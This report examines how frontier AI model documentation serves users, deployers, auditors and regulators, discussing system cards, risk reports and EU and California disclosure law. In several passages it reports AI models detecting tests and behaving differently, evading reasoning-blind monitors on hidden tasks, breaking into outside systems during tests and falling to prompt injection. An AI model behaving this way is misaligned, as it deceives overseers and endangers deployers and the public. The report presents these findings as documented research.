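# Designing frontier AI model documentation for users, deployers, auditors and regulators

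## What are system cards and safety reports, and what would it take to oversee a model with them?

A system card is the report that an AI company publishes with a new model. It covers what the model can do, how the company tested it, what dangers the tests found and which safeguards were added. Some companies call it a model card. "Safety report" is a broader term for any document in which a company argues how risky a model is and why releasing it is acceptable. The document may be public or available only to a government authority.

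The readers of these documents have little in common. One is wondering whether to trust a chatbot with a medical question, another is building the same model into a bank's software, and a third works for a regulator. A popular proposal is to layer the documents, with a short first page for everybody and fuller versions behind it. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, similarly called for disclosures at several levels of depth. Whether layering would help depends on what a reader should be able to do after reading.

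### From model card to risk report

This report covers documentation for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The boundary of the frontier is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Legislators have tended to use the number of computing operations in training, but that measure has become less reliable. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, the initial phase of training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of those operations when the EU drafted its AI Act. Companies now get much of their improvement from later phases and from techniques that the count can miss. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026)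 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

The system card descends from the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained model attach a one- to two-page record under nine headings: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance might vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Researchers had recently shown that commercial face recognition made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, a fault discovered only after companies had put the systems to use. The main purpose of the model card was to report results by group, since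 a good average can hide a bad result for some people. The paper's two worked examples were models with a single task each, one detecting smiles in photographs and the other detecting toxic comments.

Mitchell and colleagues also listed the readers they had in mind, from engineers and policymakers to people affected by a model's decisions, who might use the card to pursue remedies. So the format began with the hope that one short document could serve everybody.

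Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a card for the ranking of Instagram's feed, reasoning that a card about a model leaves out the system around it. Products combine several models with other software, and a company may use the same image classifier to catch harmful posts or to recommend pleasant ones. The Meta team hoped that both experts and non-experts would understand the card, but admitted that this was hard because adding or deleting a single word could invalidate a technical explanation.

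A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* applied the name to a general-purpose language model. OpenAI credited both earlier formats in a footnote and explained that its "system" included use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. The card still covered social bias but added illicit advice, weapons, cyberattacks, and an outside group's preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so there is far more to report, and current system cards are many times the length of the two pages Mitchell and colleagues envisaged.

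No one enforces consistent use of the terms "model card" and "system card." Anthropic recorded on February 6, in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, that it had changed "model card" to "system card" on page 13. On February 10, it called the previous model's document a "model card" again.

The risk report is the newest of these documents. Anthropic (2026) committed in February to publishing one every three to six months, with some redactions, and to bringing in outside reviewers in certain circumstances. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organization GovAI, a risk report differs from a system card by assessing overall risk and giving the company's reasons for going ahead. This makes it an argument, unlike a system card, which is mostly descriptive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, is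 organized by threat and sets out numbered claims under sabotage. In a separate report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic put the risk of sabotage by the model at "very low but not negligible". To use that rating, a reader has to check whether the underlying claims support it. Williams and Freund also point out that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

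Four kinds of reader matter most here. Users ask a chatbot questions or give it work. Deployers are the businesses and public bodies that build a model into their own products or work. Auditors are outside experts who check a company's claims. Brundage and colleagues want them to have deep access to non-public information, because many important details are legitimately confidential. Regulators enforce the law and may receive documents that the public never sees. These readers differ in what they can do at least as much as in what they know. A user can stop using the product, and a deployer can pick another model, add safeguards or press the supplier for answers. An auditor can publish a finding, and a regulator can open an investigation.

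### Layering, standardizing and tailoring

Proposals for serving all these readers tend to run together three design choices.

Layering means putting a short version first and letting the reader go on to fuller versions of the same content. Privacy policies are the usual model. Privacy Patterns' *Layered Policy Design*, an entry in an online catalogue of design solutions, has three tiers: a short notice that highlights practices a person might not expect, a longer policy in sections, and the whole legal text. However, the versions can contradict each other unless the company updates them together.

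Standardizing means every company fills in the same rows, worded the same way and in the same order. NTIA found little standardization in 2024. Meta had broken down the training data of its first LLaMA model by source, then described the data for LLaMA 2 only as a "new mix" from public sources. OpenAI declined to explain how it had built the dataset for GPT-4. Both companies cited the Mitchell paper in their documentation.

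Tailoring means giving different readers different content. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed formats and 21 empirical studies. It describes a health data project in which the machine-learning experts cared most about what the dataset contained, while the healthcare experts wanted to know about diagnoses and how hospitals had collected the records.

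A document can have any one of these features without the others. The nutrition panel on a packet of biscuits is standardized, but it has no fuller version and is the same for every shopper. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is modestly layered, since it opens with an executive summary, but it follows a structure Anthropic chose for itself rather than a standard one. A confidential memo to a regulator is tailored but may be neither layered nor standardized. The categories do overlap slightly. Winecoff and Bogen treat them as separate decisions but note that the level of detail can itself be a way of tailoring.

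Distinguishing these approaches matters for both evidence and trust. If an experiment finds that a one-page standard table works better than a ten-page policy, the cause may be the table's fixed rows or simply its shorter length. A sceptical user of a layered document can keep reading until she reaches the fullest version, but a user of a tailored document has to trust that her version omits nothing she would have wanted to see.

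### From reading to a response

Publishing information does not by itself make anyone safer. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, worked out what has to happen in between by studying eight American disclosure systems, from nutrition labels to reports of toxic pollution. They called it the action cycle, and it has six parts:

1. a disclosure system;
2. new information;
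3. the user's perception and calculation;
4. the user's action;
5. the discloser's perception and calculation;
6. the discloser's response.

The favourite example, with which Fung, Graham and Weil (2009), in *What Makes Transparency Work?*, open a chapter of their book *Full Disclosure*, is the hygiene grade that restaurants in Los Angeles County must post in their windows. A diner sees the letter at the door, at the moment of choosing, and can walk to the place across the street. The owner notices the empty tables and cleans the kitchen. (Researchers dispute whether fewer people fell ill as a result, but the mechanism is easy to follow.)

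Other disclosure systems broke down before the information led to change. Fung and colleagues found that most patients ignored hospital report cards and kept asking their doctors and families. Labels on hazardous chemicals in workplaces had little impact, partly because workers had few other job options and little power to change their working conditions.

Frontier model documents are so long and so full of argument that "perception and calculation" covers most of the difficulty, so it helps to split that step up. A document supports oversight only if a reader can:

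1. notice it, in time for whatever decision they face;
2. find the part that bears on their problem;
3. understand that part;
4. judge it, which means deciding whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion and whether the remaining risk is acceptable for their purpose;
5. act in a way that reaches the company, so that the company responds.

Studies of AI documentation have found people struggling at several of these steps. In one study that Winecoff and Bogen review, a participant said of searching through a model card, "I would lose patience after 30-40 seconds", and a significant proportion of non-technical practitioners could not correctly identify the model's basic purpose. In another study, some of the 23 practitioners received documentation for a dataset, and the rest received only the dataset and a scenario. Those with documentation were more likely to spot ethical problems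 unprompted, but both groups struggled to plan how to deal with them. The sample is small, but it suggests that better documentation can help people notice problems without helping them decide what to do about them.

Companies often react before any reader does, so this test may seem too strict. Fung and colleagues report that manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures came out. Writing things down may also make developers more careful, though the evidence for that is thin. But early reactions like the manufacturers' depend on managers expecting that somebody will read the figures and be able to act on them.

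The appearance of oversight is a break in the chain that readers don't notice, whereas someone who gives up on page 12 knows she hasn't finished. Fung and colleagues give an everyday example in which a shopper reads the nutrition labels and picks the cookies with fewer calories, but takes home more saturated fat. She has used the information without lowering her risk of heart disease.

In AI documents, the flaw that readers miss is often an omission. NTIA observed that when each company chooses its own headings, readers struggle to tell what a company is obscuring from what it does not know. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disclosed the omissions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It announced at the top that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and it described the important gaps.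 Readers therefore know that they cannot fully check METR's conclusions. Without the notice, they would have taken the report for a complete case.

### How to measure understanding

Researchers can test the middle links by experiment. In a comprehension study, they recruit people who resemble the intended readers and randomly assign them to different formats, such as a full system card or the same card with a one-page summary in front. People who choose to read a long document differ from people who choose a summary. Random assignment spreads those differences across the groups, so a large gap in scores probably comes from the format.

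Everyone then answers the same questions, and accuracy is the share they get right. A group that sees no document provides a baseline, since guessing among four options already yields 25 percent. Some questions must cover material outside the summary, because otherwise the test would favor the summary over longer formats. Researchers also record how long each person takes. A format that gives the same accuracy in a third of the time helps a busy deployer, while quick wrong answers are a warning sign.

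Confidence is the measure most relevant to the appearance of oversight. After each answer, participants state how sure they are, from 0 to 100 percent, and the researchers subtract average accuracy from average confidence. Suppose that readers of the full card get 60 percent right and feel 62 percent sure, while readers of the summary get 65 percent right and feel 90 percent sure. The summary's readers are more accurate, but they are overconfident by 25 points instead of 2, and a deployer who is wrong and certain is less likely to check the full card.

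In such studies, researchers give people the document and often pay them to read it, so the results are weak evidence of whether anyone would notice it in ordinary life or what they would do next.

Reading-ease scores are a tempting substitute because a computer can produce one in a second without recruiting any readers. The best-known formula, Flesch's, is 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word), and a higher result means easier text. The formula doesn't take meaning into account. "The model is safe" scores about 97 and "The model is not safe" scores about 100, so the warning is rated slightly easier to read. Shuffling the words of either sentence would not change its score. People also may not know what a short word means. According to Fung and colleagues, most American shoppers do not understand "protein" or "calorie" on a food label. A terrible score is a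 fair reason to suspect that a text is hard to understand, but a good score shows only that its words and sentences are short.

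## What do the companies publish now, and what do its different readers need?

Most frontier models now come with a card of some kind. xAI published its first extensive card late, with Grok 4.6 in August 2026, according to *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026). That post, in the newsletter Free Systems, is a useful census of these cards.

### How long the cards are, and why they are hard to compare

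Campsie and colleagues collected roughly 476,000 words across 22 model and system cards, along with launch pages and evaluation reports. They put the average system card at about 30,700 words, which takes two hours to read at 250 words a minute. Dividing the total by 22 gives only about 21,600 words, because the total also includes model cards, which must be a good deal shorter. At most 15 of the 22 can be system cards, since 16 of average length would exceed the total. If 14 are, the other eight average about 5,800 words, and neither average describes a typical document.

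Anthropic writes the longest cards, and they are growing. In his late 2025 post *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted Anthropic's "150 page book" on that model with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro. He complained that both companies mentioned informative tests without giving the results. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long. The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as one model with two levels of safeguards, is more than 210.

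OpenAI's system cards are shorter. The longest in Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website covering 28 models from nine companies, is for GPT-6 Astra. It has about 28,000 words, according to the site, which is fewer than the average system card. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *GPT 5.5*, called an earlier OpenAI card "stingy" beside Anthropic's "giant doorstops". He reads these documents for a living, and a user with one question about a chatbot would probably complain that they are too long.

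Even a careful reader would struggle to compare two models from their cards. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards consist mostly of benchmarks, the standard tests of ability that many companies run, while others give more room to safety tests or the decision to release. The number of quantitative tests reported ranges from a handful to dozens. Companies that report the same benchmark may let their models reason for different lengths of time, run different subsets of the tasks or wrap the models in different software, and any of these can change the score. Several familiar benchmarks no longer separate the best models, which all score near the ceiling. Harder replacements help, but they make it more difficult to compare new models with earlier releases. Some of the most important properties are difficult to test because a model may recognize a test and behave differently in it.

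These obstacles call for different remedies. A standardized format could settle which tests every company reports and under what conditions. A summary at the top of each card would make it quicker to read but would not fix the mismatch in what companies report. Neither would address the problem of a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested.

### Inside the card for Claude Opus 5.5

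Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, the day it released the model. The card opens with an executive summary that gives each area of testing a paragraph or so. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from three weeks earlier, shows how such a document continues. It has four pages of summary, five pages of contents, a short introduction and then seven areas in this order:

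| Area | Pages | Some of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 14–44 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Cyber | 45–58 | Finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 59–76 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias |
| Agentic safety | 77–89 | Misuse of the model as an agent, hijacking by outsiders |
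| Alignment | 90–138 | Honesty, misbehavior on the model's own initiative |
| Model welfare | 139–165 | The model's apparent preferences and moods |
| Capabilities | 166–205 | Coding, science, office work, healthcare |

The headings are organized by subject or test rather than by reader. Their order suits someone worried about catastrophe, but a business that wants to know whether strangers can hijack its customer-service agent has to go to page 81.

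The Opus 5.5 summary is fairly frank. Anthropic admits that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in one set of tests, and that in longer conversations it had become worse at handling requests about surveillance and influence operations. But the paragraphs on catastrophic risk, cyber, safeguards and agentic safety contain almost no figures and mostly compare Opus 5.5 with earlier Claude models, in phrases like "at or slightly above". Readers who don't know how an earlier model such as Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved can't tell whether these comparisons are reassuring.

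The summary has only one sentence on whether the model might cause a catastrophe by acting in ways Anthropic did not intend, and it describes the risk as "low, as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report". For catastrophic risks, Anthropic uses each system card to update the latest Risk Report, so that it doesn't have to restate a long argument with every release.

It also means that checking the "low" rating takes a lot of work. In Anthropic's August report, the part on misalignment starts on page 17 and continues past page 80. It rests on eight numbered claims, the first of which is "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do harm without being caught. Opus 5.5 came out a month later, so its card has to extend the argument to a model that the report did not cover. Anthropic did this in three pages in the Fable 5.1 card. A reader who wants to judge the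 rating therefore needs to read the summary, the update behind it and more than 60 pages of a separate, redacted document.

Because cards and reports come out on separate schedules, someone who reads only the card can also miss a change in a rating. Anthropic's July card rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 "very low". In its August report, the company raised its estimate to low because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

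Anthropic also publishes shorter versions. The safety paragraph on its launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026), opens by reporting that the model got the best scores of any model on the company's automated test of behavior. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) summarizes each model in plainer language and explains technical terms. So there are already about five layers, from the launch paragraph down to the Risk Report. Unfortunately, the Hub entries don't all cover the same topics. The one for Claude Sonnet 5.5 covers political even-handedness and honesty, the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 covers elections and agentic safety, and the one for Opus 5.5 covers disordered eating and attempts to break out of a sandbox (a walled-off computer environment). All three also cover catastrophic risk.

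### What each reader has to decide

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that a company deciding what to disclose should start with the decisions its readers face. They say investors allocate capital, governments make and enforce rules, civil society groups campaign for people affected by the technology, and researchers plan safety work. They conclude that a single report won't satisfy all these readers, because some care about the model, some about the product around it and some about the company. Both have a background in sustainability reporting. They also have a stake in the answer, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has drafted its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it.

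They also borrow a test from financial reporting. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the main readers' decisions. Because obscuring counts, a company can fail this test with a fact that it published but made hard to find in a 200-page document.

| Reader | Decision | Facts it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whether to rely on an answer, and what to tell the chatbot | How often the model invents facts or sounds too sure; what the company does with conversations |
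| Deployer | Whether to build on this model, and which safeguards to add | Results on similar tasks, with and without safeguards; changes since the last model |
| Auditor | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion | Test conditions, missing results, limits on outside testers |
| Regulator | Whether to ask questions, investigate or demand a change | Which danger thresholds the model reached; incidents; who is responsible |
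| Legislator | Whether to write new rules, and for whom | What models from different companies can do; which harms existing rules miss |

A user who wonders whether to trust Opus 5.5 with a medical question gets little help from its Hub entry, which covers calorie targets and sandboxes but not how often the model makes things up. In the more useful entry for Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model answered more factual questions correctly than its predecessor and also gave slightly more wrong answers. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic disclosed "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. This may be the most valuable sentence in the document for a user. It is in the summary's paragraph on alignment, while the section on overconfidence is on page 109 and the healthcare results are on page 184.

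She may also want to know whether Anthropic trains its models on her conversations. The Hub entries for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 list "user data" among the training sources. In the matching passages of the two system cards, Anthropic lists public information, "public and private datasets" and synthetic data, but doesn't mention users. Private datasets may well include user data, so this needn't be a contradiction, but in layered documentation the fuller version is supposed to contain everything in the short one. The Sonnet 5.5 entry is the clearest, because Anthropic specifies there that user data may come from feedback, bug reports or people who have explicitly allowed it.

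A deployer building a coding agent will probably want to know how readily the model would help someone write malware. The executive summary for Opus 5.5 gives its ranking (last) but no figure, and the model's Hub entry doesn't cover the subject. Anthropic gives the figure as a comparison in the entry for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October. Opus 5.5 refused 81.0 percent of harmful coding requests, against 88.5 percent for Mythos 5.1. The test ran 61 requests 10 times each, so Opus 5.5 failed to refuse about 116 times out of 610 and Mythos 5.1 about 70 times. Anthropic ran the test without the extra safeguards in its products, so the result is a poor estimate of how a finished product would behave, but it is still a good reason for a deployer to add its own protections.

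Averages can hide a deployer's risk too. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. In one test of Haiku 5.5, the chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 7.1 percent overall, but 0.2 percent for coding tasks and 24.4 percent when the model operated a computer through its screen. A company that relied on the overall figure for a screen-operating assistant would underestimate its risk more than threefold. Anthropic publishes the breakdown in the Hub entry, so the short version serves the deployer well here.

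Practical advice for deployers is scattered. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a page of developer documentation, covers changes in behavior since Opus 5, unattended tasks and refusals triggered by safeguards. In a passage about suicide and self-harm in the Hub entry for Fable 5.1, Anthropic urges developers whose users may be in distress to apply protections comparable to its own. Deployers could act on that advice now, but they may not think to look for it there. They also need to know how well a model's safeguards hold up under further training. Winecoff and Bogen say companies should disclose this, because methods that keep a general-purpose model from producing harmful output may stop working once somebody trains it further for a specific task.

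Long cards can be useful to auditors, who care about the conditions behind a result. The Fable 5.1 card has a section on possible blind spots in the automated behavior test and another on how reliable the whole alignment assessment is. OpenAI states in its GPT-5.5 card that it ran the tests offline unless noted, and that it generally treats the results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting of the same model that uses extra parallel computing. It also discloses that it tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed, so an auditor can question that judgment.

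Shorter texts tend to leave out conditions like these. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to test the capabilities of Opus 5.5. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR warned that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it did not assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. It also disclosed that Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit the text. In the executive summary, Anthropic described this work only as external testing that "produced findings consistent with this determination". On the launch page, Anthropic named METR as one of the external evaluators that had tested the model before release. These statements are all accurate, but a reader of the launch page could easily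 conclude that METR had vouched for the model's safety.

The Hub entry for Opus 5.5 also has an omission that is harder to notice. It reports that monitors with access to the model's reasoning almost always caught it when it tried to carry out a hidden task. But the Haiku 5.5 entry reports that Opus 5.5 succeeded 49 percent of the time on one test when the monitor couldn't read its reasoning. Anthropic can fairly defend the omission, since its own monitors do read the reasoning in practice. An auditor would still want both findings, because together they show how heavily the company's confidence depends on being able to read that reasoning. A deployer whose monitoring software records only the agent's actions would want both too.

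The current order suits a regulator better because the company's danger thresholds come first. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help produce known chemical and biological weapons but not develop new ones. On automated AI research, the Hub entry is more useful than the executive summary. It gives Opus 5.5's score of 55.8 percent on a test built from engineering problems Anthropic's staff had solved, and the score of about 85 percent that Anthropic would expect from a model able to replace its research staff. A regulator can compare the next model's score with the same 85 percent figure.

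It is harder to find out who is responsible for these judgments. Allison-Hope and Wallace think such information, including which executive and board members are responsible for risk, is more likely to be material than lists of a company's programs. The Fable 5.1 card's table of contents has no heading on the subject. Anthropic's August Risk Report has a section on changes to governance and review, and the company describes its legal compliance in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

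Legislators and their staff have the least time to read model documentation. *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, a brief by Brooks, Huang and Mace for the Aspen Strategy Group, proposes a separate plain-language card for them. It would cover a model's purpose, the origin of its data, its performance before and after release, its known limitations, its effects on society and its foreign competitors. The US standards agency, NIST, would draw up a template, and other agencies would adapt it.

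The brief includes a sample plain-language rewrite, which unintentionally shows how hard such rewriting is. In its model card for Llama 3.1, Meta wrote that it used human feedback to align the model with "human preferences for helpfulness and safety". The plain version mentions human feedback but leaves out its purpose, including safety, which a legislator would surely ask about. It also adds a claim that no humans monitored the initial training, which is not in the quoted original.

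Brooks and colleagues give a stronger example. Researchers had found images of child sexual abuse in a dataset widely used to train image models. One model trained on data from the dataset's developer had more than a million downloads in September 2024, and its card warned only of "strongly discomforting and disturbing content". That warning was easy to understand, but a legislator needed to know what the researchers had found, and simpler language would not have added that information.

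### The case for a single shared document

There is a serious argument against writing a separate document for each reader, even if they all need different facts. Google researchers made it for Data Cards, their format for documenting datasets, which they described as a boundary object. The term comes from sociology and means something that groups with different expertise can all use for their own purposes while still referring to the same thing. For example, a tourist and a bus planner look for different things on a city map, but they can point to the same spot if they disagree about where a street goes.

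The argument is strong for frontier models. A deployer who doubts a refusal rate, an auditor who tests it and a regulator who asks about it should all be looking at the same number. The 81.0 percent figure matters to all three, and a company that writes a separate document for each has to recognize that it belongs in every one. Winecoff and Bogen concede that several tailored documents are harder to maintain than one, and the "user data" discrepancy suggests that Anthropic already has trouble keeping its versions consistent.

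A full public document also helps people who never open it. Campsie and colleagues describe how Mowshowitz reconstructs the evidence and caveats in analyses that are often book-length. Journalists, researchers and rival companies can do the same, and an ordinary user may hear about a problem from one of them. If the company instead split the material into private briefings, nobody outside could check whether it had told the regulator and the customer the same thing.

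Winecoff and Bogen, by contrast, argue that no single form of documentation can serve every group equally well. Dense technical reports are valuable to AI researchers but may be inaccessible to everyone else. The technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires is meant to help policymakers evaluate how a company manages risk, and it will probably lack the practical details a deployer needs. Too much detail overwhelms people, but cutting too much leaves out something critical. Google also designed Data Cards for datasets, and a general-purpose model has far more uses, and so far more groups of readers, than most datasets do. If most of those groups never read past the summary of a 210-page card, they don't share the document in practice.

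The arguments for sharing support keeping a single record, so that readers can settle disagreements and notice discrepancies. The objections are mostly to making every reader start from the same document. A company could therefore keep one full public record and write a separate short guide for each kind of reader, as long as every statement in a guide also appears in the record and cites the relevant section. Confidential evidence would still need separate handling. The Hub already provides some of these references. For Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic puts the full card's section number next to many of its safety findings. For Opus 5.5, the more capable model, it gives a section number for capabilities but none for the safety findings.

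## What does the law say each reader must be told?

The EU and three American states require AI companies to give particular facts to particular people, some publicly and some in confidence. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) pointed out that California's SB 53 requires companies to publish the disclosures on their websites, whereas the EU AI Act requires them to send similar ones directly to regulators. That is roughly right, although each law requires some public disclosures and some made directly to regulators.

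### The EU's tick-boxes

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to inform the businesses that build on their models. The EU's Code of Practice offers a voluntary way to meet these requirements, and companies that don't sign it must comply another way. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

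The Code includes a standardized *Model Documentation Form* with rows on a model's size, uses, data and training. Each row has three tick boxes to show who the information is for. The first is for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The second is for the national authorities in each member state, and the third is for downstream providers, the businesses that build AI systems on somebody else's model.

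Take an invented model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations of training computation. Its maker would report those two facts like this:

| Row | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1.6 × 10¹² | More than 1 trillion | More than 1 trillion |
| Training computation | 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁵ operations | Nothing |

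The AI Office gets the model's parameter count and training computation to two significant figures. Everyone else gets the parameter count as one of eight ranges, the highest of which has no upper limit. National authorities get only the order of magnitude of the computation. This shows roughly how the model compares with 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", but it is too coarse to distinguish the model from a successor trained with twice as much computation.

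This is tailoring by level of detail. It isn't layering, because a downstream provider who sees the range can't go on to the exact figure. But both versions describe the same fact in the same row, so the AI Office could catch a company that gave its customers the wrong range.

A deployer loses little by not knowing a model's exact size. Only downstream providers receive the form's rows on the hardware and software the model requires and the technical means of integrating it. These rows partly address Winecoff and Bogen's worry that the Act's documentation would lack practical details. All three readers learn from a tick-box whether the training data included user data. A business customer could therefore use the form to answer this question, which Anthropic's Hub and system cards leave unclear.

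Some of the other divisions are harder to defend. Only the authorities learn how a company looked for biases in its training data, or how it screened its sources for illegal content and personal data. A bank that builds a loan adviser on the model has good reason to want to know both.

The form's biggest gap is that it has no row for safety test results. A company must record the energy it used in training, but not how often the model refuses harmful requests or obeys instructions planted by an attacker. A deployer won't find a figure like Opus 5.5's 81.0 percent refusal rate in any column.

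She can ask for it, though. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, an online copy of the Code's rules for using the form, shows that companies must give downstream providers their column of the form without waiting for a request. They must also answer further questions, normally within 14 days, if the answers are necessary to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. Companies can still invoke trade secrets, and a customer has to know enough to ask the right question.

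Authorities receive information from the form only when the AI Office requests it. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only the items strictly necessary for the task. National authorities must go through the AI Office. Everyone who receives the information must keep it confidential. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing some of it, but the only thing the Act requires every company to publish is a summary of the content it used for training.

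Regulators are entitled to the most detail but receive none until they ask. An office that automatically received every form for every model would probably leave most of them unread. But this arrangement depends on authorities having a reason to ask. For national authorities, the main reason named in the Code is to check "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, that run on another company's model. Those checks are some way off because a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

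### The Model Report

For models with systemic risk, safety results go into a separate document, the Safety and Security Model Report. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, the company must give the AI Office access to this report by the time the model goes on the EU market. A company acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer if it provides an interim version first.

Much like Anthropic's Risk Report, the Model Report is an argument that the model's remaining risk is acceptable. The company describes the model, its tests and its safeguards, and includes any reports from outside evaluators. It must then justify accepting that risk, state how much margin for error it has allowed, and identify foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Those conditions are especially useful to a regulator. If a company writes that its safety case depends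 on being able to read the model's reasoning, the AI Office can ask, when the next model comes out, whether its reasoning is still readable.

The public is entitled to much less. A signatory must publish a summary of the Model Report only if, and only so far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The summary must outline the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but the signatory may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It doesn't need to publish a summary if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a model it has already assessed.

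The company makes the first judgment about whether publication is necessary. If its website has no summary, a reader can't tell whether the model was safe enough not to need one or the company interpreted the condition in its own favor. Most of the big developers publish far more than the rule requires in their system cards, so the rule matters mainly as a minimum for a company that decides to publish less.

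### The AI Office's first requests

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models to test them and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Before then, the office could do little beyond receiving information and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with companies, which the European Commission says it had been doing since 2025.

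The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" but was less simple than the title suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about the duties that apply only to them.

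The EU sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, asking about safety, security and how they train their models, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), published by the news service MLex. A Commission spokesman said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Nemko Digital, a compliance consultancy, citing a Euractiv report, says the AI Office asked about protection against model theft, physical security and the access that companies allow outside evaluators.

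The Model Documentation Form has no row for those last three subjects. Security had become urgent after the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests, and nobody drafting a form in 2025 could have been expected to foresee that. A standard form makes companies easier to compare, but a regulator also needs to be able to ask about new subjects.

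The requests are a preliminary step that may or may not lead to an investigation. The Commission hasn't named the companies, and their answers are confidential, so outsiders know little beyond the topics. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened new ways to alert it to problems, with separate tools for complaints and for whistleblowers, and a channel that downstream providers can use. A deployer who gets an evasive answer from a supplier can now report it.

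### California's public report and private summaries

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows two levels of duty. Any company that releases a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report at or before the release, with seven items:

1. the company's website;
2. a way for a person to contact the company;
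3. the release date;
4. the languages the model supports;
5. the kinds of output it produces;
6. its intended uses;
7. any general restrictions on its use.

None of the seven items is about danger. A company with annual revenue of $499 million could satisfy the law with half a page that looks official and reassuring but is almost useless to a reader.

Companies that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in revenue must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under their "frontier AI framework". The framework is a standing document in which the company explains, among other things, how it sets danger thresholds, chooses safeguards and responds to incidents. These companies must publish their frameworks and comply with them, which makes a previously voluntary commitment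 enforceable.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. Ordinary failures, such as invented medical facts, are outside the definition even if they affect millions of people.

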